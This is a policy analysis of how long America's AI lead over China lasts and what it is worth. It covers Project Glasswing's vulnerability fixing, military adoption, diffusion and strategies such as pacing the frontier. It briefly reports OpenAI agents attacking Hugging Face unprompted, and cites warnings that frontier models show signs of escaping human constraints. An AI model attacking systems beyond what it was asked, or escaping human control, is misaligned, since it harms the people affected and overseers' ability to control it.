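Mythos Preview has the best-documented delay. Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even then, only selected organisations could use it. The public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview.

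If Chinese companies released their models immediately, American delays like these would add between six weeks and three and a half months to the public lag, depending on whether the lag is measured from announcement or general release. Chinese companies also test models before launch, so the real addition is smaller, but nobody has published their dates. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. Mythos Preview may also be unusual, because Anthropic restricted access to it over its hacking ability.

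scaling01 also argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models, and that this explained why Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra in September, but that does not show how long it had been finished. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would take about 11 months from the April announcement to match Mythos Preview overall, or about nine if Moonshot kept up its own pace. At hacking, at least, this was too long: Kimi K3.1 Pro, released six and a half months after the announcement, matched even the newer Mythos 5.

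Keeping a model private also slows diffusion, because rivals can't train on its answers. A company that used its best model only for its own research would get the speed-up while revealing less to rivals, but it would lose revenue it needs for chips.

### Limits on the feedback

A thousand AI researchers can propose experiments far faster than a company can run them, so if compute is a strict bottleneck, adding more researchers soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. One version of their model implied that research labour can replace compute, while another, which allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models, implied that it can't.

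A shortage of compute would slow the feedback, but it would not help China. If research depends on chips, the country with more of them keeps an advantage. Under Greenblatt's rule, seven times as much compute makes research 2.4 times as fast, even if both sides have equally good researchers and models.

People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the code, human review held everything up. If half of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can go at most twice as fast.

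Research may also become harder as AI uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, starting with the low-hanging fruit. Falling returns would slow the leader more than its followers, who can still adopt improvements the leader has already found. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from many small steps of the kind Claude now does well, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. But skill at small steps won't be enough if only an idea of that importance can restore fast progress. The METR note reviews these and other bottlenecks, finds none of the evidence overwhelming, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

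Followers can also automate their research. According to scaling01, the open-weight Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code speeds up experiments and is especially valuable to a developer with few chips. For now, better models seem to give American companies only a modest advantage in research.

A rival that expected to fall behind for good might act before that happened. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a game in which the United States and China would both gain most from cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that belief in an overwhelming and lasting advantage could by itself push states into a dangerous race. Sabotage would have to come early to work. In Sytsma's simulations, when the follower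 began obstructing the leader's research and expansion once the leader was five times as rich, it prevented runaway dominance in only 12 per cent of the cases driven by AI research.

The US government could also weaken the feedback. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing dangerous progress would bar companies from using an AI model in their research until nine months after it finished training. Since China's best models are four to eight months behind, American researchers would then be using models no better than the newest Chinese ones, and their main remaining advantage would be chips.

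## What can be done with a lead of a few months?

A lead of four to eight months is long enough to make money from a new model and to fix a good deal of software. Weapons and economies change much more slowly, so the lead mostly runs out before anyone can use it there.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, called it "a step up over previous frontier models". It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

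Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June, it added about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

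Developers can control who uses a closed model, but not who uses an open-weight one. UK AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models, which it estimates at four to seven months for hacking, as "preparation time" for defenders. This works only if defenders get the closed model early and can repair their systems before open-weight models catch up.

### How long did defenders have?

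Defenders had almost seven months before anyone could download an equivalent model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and it matched Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, in UK AISI's hacking tests on simulated networks. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, and the institute warned that the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

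A weaker version of the capability spread sooner. The weights of Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, were due by 27 July, less than four months after Glasswing began. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it was given initial access.

Many defenders had much less than seven months. The second group of partners joined in June, and Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. Claude Fable 5, the comparable public model, was available for only three days in June before the government's order took it offline for a time. Anthropic runs a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. It expanded the programme on 6 October, less than three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

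### What did they fix?

The best public record of defenders' progress covers open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in this software. Its count for 2 November, within days of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, shows how much defenders had achieved by then.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
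| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

A lag of four months leaves ample time to repair a single flaw. A security firm reproduces the flaw and writes a report, and a maintainer then designs a fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. By convention, users then have about 45 days to update before the finder publishes the details. If the firm reports the flaw promptly, the whole process can take little more than two months.

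The difficulty is the number of flaws. Claude made finding them much faster, but people still had to check, report and repair them, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches around the start of September and 629 two months later, an increase of about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported, though they will reject some of those reports.

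Critics think Glasswing has achieved even less. The security company VulnCheck points out in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic's detailed public ledger marks only 217 flaws as fixed. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger and the dashboard already did not match in September. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust figures they could not check.

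Many of the flaws may also be less dangerous than they first appeared. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less alarming, but Glasswing's achievement is also smaller. By November, VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of them may have been hard to exploit, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

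Companies that control their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but that figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many flaws were fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products, so the total number of repairs is unknown, though it is certainly well above 629.

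### Did defenders need the best model?

Some of this work did not require the best model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so the increase may be due more to spending than to the model. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, which was minor.

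Epoch AI found a clearer advance in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was two to three months ahead. Defenders can use an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but attackers gain more from this skill because they need only one usable flaw and don't have to wait for a volunteer to approve anything. An intelligence agency with sole use of such a model for six months could break into networks and keep its access after the lead ended.

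The lag also gives defenders a warning, even if they can't use the leading model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has completed UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should do the same between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

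### Thirty days to field a model

A country's lead in releasing models helps its armed forces only if they also put those models into service first. If both sides take two years, a six-month lead in release is still a six-month lead in service. That advantage matters only if a crisis or war occurs during those six months.

The Pentagon is trying to field AI faster. The AI strategy that ordered it to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release also creates a board to remove bureaucratic barriers, as Dotterrer describes for the Modern War Institute. The strategy tells officials to measure "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables".

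Meeting that deadline could help more than lengthening the lag. In the earlier example, a six-month American lead disappeared because American forces took 18 months to field a model and Chinese forces took 12. If American forces took one month instead, they would have the capability 17 months before Chinese forces. Even if China fielded its models on the day of release, American forces would be five months ahead.

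Thirty days is plausible for a model that runs in a commercial data centre and helps staff write code, summarise reports or plan supplies. It is much harder to achieve on a ship, in an aircraft or at a forward base, where connections may fail and power is limited. Engineers have to adapt the model to the computers available there, and Dotterrer points out that they have to start again with each new generation.

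Weapons take longer still. The F-117 stealth aircraft entered service seven and a half years after Lockheed won the contract for its prototype. Adding software to an existing weapon should take less time than developing a new aircraft, but testers have to find out how the software behaves in unfamiliar conditions. If testing took 18 months and OpenAI kept releasing models at the pace it did after GPT-5, it would release about six newer models before the tests finished. The armed forces would then have to choose between using an old model and testing a new one less thoroughly.

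Dotterrer gives no figures on how often the Pentagon meets its deadline, so the directive is better evidence of its intentions than of its speed. His account of staffing is discouraging. The US Army sends officers to Carnegie Mellon University to learn machine learning, but the four-year programme makes them miss posts they need for promotion, so they have a worse promotion record than the army as a whole. In December 2025 the army created a separate career track for AI specialists, which may help.

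Dotterrer and Shannon Vaughn, a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, think China's institutions are better suited to rapid military adoption. A policy called military-civil fusion is meant to let the armed forces buy commercial technology, test it and then order more. But Dotterrer doesn't say how long China takes to field new systems, and the papers and patents by Chinese military researchers that Reuters examined are evidence of experiments, not of systems in service. This evidence doesn't show which country will field AI faster.

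### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past general-purpose technologies by spreading them widely, not by inventing them first. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing.

Ding uses historical cases to distinguish inventing a technology from adopting it widely. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industry and became the leading economy. In the 1980s, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding attributes such differences largely to education, arguing that a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to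 local uses more than it needs a few exceptional inventors.

A head start of a few months matters little over the years it takes to spread AI through an economy. Suppose the leader does this at a steady pace over ten years, while the follower starts six months later but takes nine years, also at a steady pace. After five years both will be halfway, and from then on the follower will be ahead.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and AI may spread faster than machines did because companies can install it as software. But companies still have to reorganise work, train staff and connect a model to their records, which takes years even when the model is available immediately.

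### Does China adopt AI faster?

Ding's argument seems to favour China, since its government puts more emphasis than Washington on using AI throughout the economy, but he has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will give it a decisive advantage, and China as betting on cheap, adequate models used at scale.

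The evidence so far doesn't show that China's strategy is succeeding faster. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares contradictory surveys by SAS and Coleman Parkes, by McKinsey, and by Microsoft.

| Survey | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
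| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the surveys count as adoption. In the SAS survey, China was well ahead in using generative AI, but the United States was slightly ahead in fully integrating it into business. Microsoft's percentages are higher for the United States, but China would still have about 150 million users to America's 58 million because its population is larger. None of the surveys measures how much more people produce with AI, and all three predate the models of 2026.

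China is ahead in factory automation, with just over two million industrial robots in 2024 compared with about 394,000 in the United States. Many of those robots repeat fixed movements and don't need advanced AI, though factories that have them may find it easier to add AI later. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which is how most companies use large models. Chinese companies' low use of the cloud makes it harder for them to adopt and upgrade AI, according to CSIS.

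American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A country can therefore gain from an AI model it didn't build, which supports Ding's view that the inventor keeps only part of the benefit.

### Paying for the next model

Ding's argument does not account for the revenue that a short lead can bring. A company can charge higher prices while it has the best model, and a few months of that income help to pay for the next one. By the time rivals catch up, the company may have a better model to sell.

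American developers have earned far more direct revenue than Chinese ones by keeping their models closed, according to Chan. American companies also invest far more. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Sales of frontier models pay for only part of that spending. The four companies also earn money from advertising, shopping and other services, and much of the wider investment in American AI depends on expectations of large productivity gains. CSIS warns that investors could withdraw their money if those gains don't arrive. The leader will also find it harder to charge a premium if customers decide that a cheaper model from six months ago is good enough.

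Frontier revenue can therefore help American companies to remain first, while the wider economic benefits go to whichever country uses AI best.

### Four months or eight?

Doubling a four-month lead would greatly help a developer, which could charge a premium for twice as long. It would also help armed forces that field software within a month, because they would have a new capability to themselves for at least seven months instead of three.

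Software companies could use the extra four months to repair more of their own code and get customers to install the updates. Open-source maintainers would fix only about 400 more flaws in that time at their recent pace, so hiring more people to check and repair code would probably improve security more than a longer lead would. A government could use the extra time to let developers slow down for safety. But even an eight-month lead is too short to develop and certify most weapons, or to reorganise an economy around AI.

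## Should the United States build its strategy on staying ahead?

Almost nobody in the American debate wants the United States to fall behind in AI, but people disagree about what staying ahead is worth and what the country should give up for it. They favor four competing strategies: widening the lead, winning foreign customers, adopting AI faster, and keeping safeguards even if they slow progress somewhat. Each strategy depends on a different fact about how long the lead lasts.

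### Widening the lead

In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic claimed that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To do so, they would have to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of restricted chips abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking tools and deter distillation.

The claim rests on three premises: China's developers have the talent to keep up but not the compute, they have stayed close through loopholes and copying that Washington could stop, and whoever leads will shape the rules for AI. Anthropic fears a Chinese lead in AI because authoritarian governments have always been limited by needing many people to watch and arrest others, and AI could remove that limit.

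Anthropic's best argument for staying ahead is based on its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. If the United States had a lead of 12 to 24 months, China would not match a 2028 American breakthrough until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic would profit from these measures because it sells closed models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones. Chinese scholars also see a commercial interest in its other proposals. *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues that mandatory testing would cost Anthropic little, since it already tests its models, but would burden start-ups and open-source developers. But Anthropic has also turned away business. Chhabra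 (2025) said in Senate testimony for the company that it refuses to serve firms majority-owned from China, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check the claim but isn't enough to dismiss it.

Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the economist Gan's simplest model allows a rough check. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American compute advantage in 2027, from six times to 12. Halving China's relative compute would slow its research by about a quarter under Greenblatt's rule (0.5^0.45 ≈ 0.73). The table assumes that this slowdown happens now and that diffusion also halves. It shows two possibilities because nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Both are consistent with today's lag of about six months.

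| Change in December 2026 | Lag in December 2028 if diffusion now supplies 80% of China's progress | Lag if it supplies 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion halves | 10.8 months | 8.7 months |
| China's own research slows by a quarter | 6.4 months | 8.4 months |
| Both | 11.4 months | 11.9 months |

Anthropic's lower figure is just about attainable by the end of 2028, but only if both measures work. The upper figure is not. Even if diffusion had been supplying 80 per cent of China's progress and stopped entirely today, China would not be 24 months behind until late 2028.

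So this strategy depends most on whether diffusion is the reason the lag is short, and on whether Washington can stop at least half of that diffusion. Stopping that much would be hard, because distillation is only one channel, and the plan does little about published methods or the open-weight models that Chinese companies share with one another.

The strongest reply is that the American lead has shrunk under the chip controls. According to Chow, some experts put the lead at three years or more in October 2022, when the controls began. An article in Lawfare points out that it narrowed over three years of escalating restrictions, and suggests that trying to preserve it by restricting China's access may have made it shrink faster. Anthropic answers that China got around the controls. Both explanations fit the evidence, so the first year of tighter rules on rented chips will help show which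 is right. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of refusing to consider contrary evidence.

### Winning foreign customers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) treats export controls as a way to gain time. It argues that China may eventually make competitive AI chips in large numbers, and that Chinese companies could then build data centres around the world and use the revenue and data to overtake American companies. The think tank therefore wants the United States to sell other countries its whole range of chips, cloud services and models while its products are still better, with help from government financing and technical standards. It calls this "full-stack diffusion", where "diffusion" means adoption by customers, not leakage to rivals.

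The argument is persuasive because infrastructure lasts longer than a model's lead. A government that has built its data centres and trained its staff around American systems won't switch every time a Chinese company releases a better model.

The lead in chips matters most here. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, and Huawei can't yet meet demand in China. This suggests the United States will have several years to use its advantage, even if its lead in models shrinks to weeks.

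But buying American chips doesn't commit a customer to American models. Anyone can run Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia hardware, and according to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models made up about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026. China has gained customers without catching up. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites a RAND finding that China's share of the global market for language models jumped from about 3 to 13 per cent after DeepSeek released R1. The biggest gains were in developing countries and in countries close to China.

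Selling chips widely also conflicts with keeping them from China. The licence requirements in the November chip rule cover countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which are the kind of markets this strategy needs to win. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June also gave foreign buyers a reason to doubt American suppliers.

### Adoption before the frontier

Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown University, thinks Washington is preoccupied with reaching the frontier first. Masoud's paper builds on Ding's argument for spreading a technology widely. Britain once tried to keep its lead in steam power by restricting the emigration of skilled engineers, but they left anyway and the technology spread.

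The paper's best point is that adoption matters whether or not AI is easy to copy. If rivals can copy quickly, extra compute gives a temporary advantage at best, and the country whose companies and agencies use AI well leads. If chips remain scarce, other countries will depend on whoever supplies them, so the supplier gains influence by helping those countries adopt AI. Masoud would share computing capacity with allies and use the US International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43 billion of exposure in 2025, to pay for data centres and secure connections abroad. These proposals overlap with the Foundation for American Innovation's, but Masoud has a broader aim, arguing that democracies will lose legitimacy at home if they fail to deliver working digital services. Anthropic also lists political resilience among the fronts of the competition but defers the subject.

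For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security leaders on behalf of OpenAI, and many called adoption of AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared an organisation that can't absorb AI to someone with a wired jaw at a feast.

This strategy works only if the lead is short compared with the years that adoption takes, as it is at four to eight months. But each month may come to bring much more progress. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the science would have advanced by a century at the old pace, and American missile submarines designed to serve for decades might no longer be able to hide. At that rate, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and adopting last year's AI well would not make up for it.

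Hacking is a nearer exception, since an intelligence agency can use a new model without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

### Keeping safeguards

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country is safer if it develops AI faster than if it accepts any oversight that would slow development. He says this belief rests on three assumptions, all of which he considers false: that deregulation produces a durable lead, that rules badly slow innovation, and that developing AI faster makes a country safer.

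His examples come from both countries. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order as a threat to American technological leadership, and Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to copy European rules. China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, although it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Each government can point to the other as a reason to relax its rules, which leaves both countries less safe.

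Abiri's main argument is that a technical advantage disappears within months, but the rush to get it may do permanent damage. It could spread the knowledge to make a biological weapon, or lead a company to deploy a system nobody can control. As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Percentages of this kind are a poor measure, but lags of four to eight months adequately support his claim.

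The United States could still keep its lead even though no single advance gives it a lasting one. It would lose first place if safeguards stopped American companies from making new advances, so it matters how much safeguards slow them. Abiri argues that clear rules can even help, because they reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. But if safeguards slowed American progress by 10 per cent, Gan's equations imply that China's lag would shrink from six months to 5.8, or by about five days, if diffusion supplies 80 per cent of China's progress. If diffusion supplies 30 per cent, the lag would shrink to 4.4 months.

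Abiri's case therefore depends most on the lag changing little when the leader speeds up or slows down. If most of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, racing adds very little to the lead and safeguards take little away from it. The same safeguards shorten the lead by more than six weeks when the follower does most of its own research.

### Slowing down while ahead

A lead might also allow more caution. Anthropic's *2028* argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and that governments then hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. On this view, a country that wants safe AI needs a large enough lead to slow down without falling behind.

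*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that the United States start using its lead to slow AI development. Amodei proposed this because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and kept export controls in the plan. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

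How long the United States can delay dangerous capabilities without losing its lead depends on the catch-up time, not the lag. Suppose American companies drop to half speed without any agreement with China. If 80 per cent of China's progress comes from diffusion, then after two years the companies have delayed dangerous capabilities by one year and are still ahead, because China has had fewer new advances to copy and has slowed too. If only 30 per cent comes from diffusion, China draws level after about 18 months, when the delay is nine months. So Amodei's "year or two" is possible at little risk in the first case, but requires either a deal with China or much tighter controls in the second. Rhodium Group notes that this is why people who want to slow American development often want the strictest policy towards China.

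Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but objects that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the public should let the company that is winning the race help set the pace. Fudan's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 five days after calling for leading developers to be ready to slow down together. It also questions whether inspectors could verify a pause, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres.

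In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's case. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, there is no reason to assume the American government would still control it.

### Would rivals allow it?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. As Pruet and colleagues summarise the reasoning, other states could not accept the prospect of one country dominating them or the risk of that country losing control of its AI.

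This argument applies most strongly to the plan to widen the lead. China has little reason to risk a war over a six-month lead that American companies have to keep renewing, but much more reason if the lead is two years and still growing. The argument depends on whether a lead could become decisive and whether a rival would recognise this in time. In Sytsma's simulations, described earlier, sabotage rarely worked once the leader was far ahead. A rival would therefore have to strike before then, without knowing whether the lead would become decisive. This makes sabotage less certain to happen, but it also makes a mistaken attack more likely.

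Supporters of a wide lead expect the opposite effect. In Anthropic's scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression and gives Beijing an incentive to cooperate on safety. Bauschard thinks Amodei has not explained how China would react.

### How the argument looks from China

Chinese officials reject the premise that anyone's safety requires American primacy. In November, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might come to threaten human survival. It blames unilateral export controls and exclusive "small circles" of countries for destroying the trust needed to cooperate on such risks. A follow-up, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi, 2026), opposes placing one country's security above another's and suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects,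 such as disaster relief and public health.

This is closer to Amodei's fears than to his remedy, and it isn't a promise to slow down. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the essay doesn't call for slower development and that some people may read it as the journal's own view. Meanwhile, Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Chinese state media treat the American strategy as a sign of weakness. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) criticize Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. Li Cheng and two co-authors, whose paper Chow reported, think China's cheap open models could help it win a long contest, which is a Chinese version of the case for adoption.

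### American policy in December 2026

The government is combining the first two of these strategies, with voluntary safeguards. On 22 September, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised to keep racing for undisputed leadership (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later, he and the heads of AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

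Policy towards China then became both stricter and more cooperative within a few days. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips, which Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reported that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so the administration could enforce it strictly or use it as leverage in negotiations. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting gives few details. The two countries are also setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

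Further controls are likely but not certain. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects support from both parties for chip legislation in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control.

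Rhodium Group describes two camps competing for Trump's support. Anthropic and its allies want to use the compute advantage before AI research becomes fully automated. Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November, and others in the industry want to keep China dependent on American compute. Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely commit to neither approach, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing continues to build its own chip industry.
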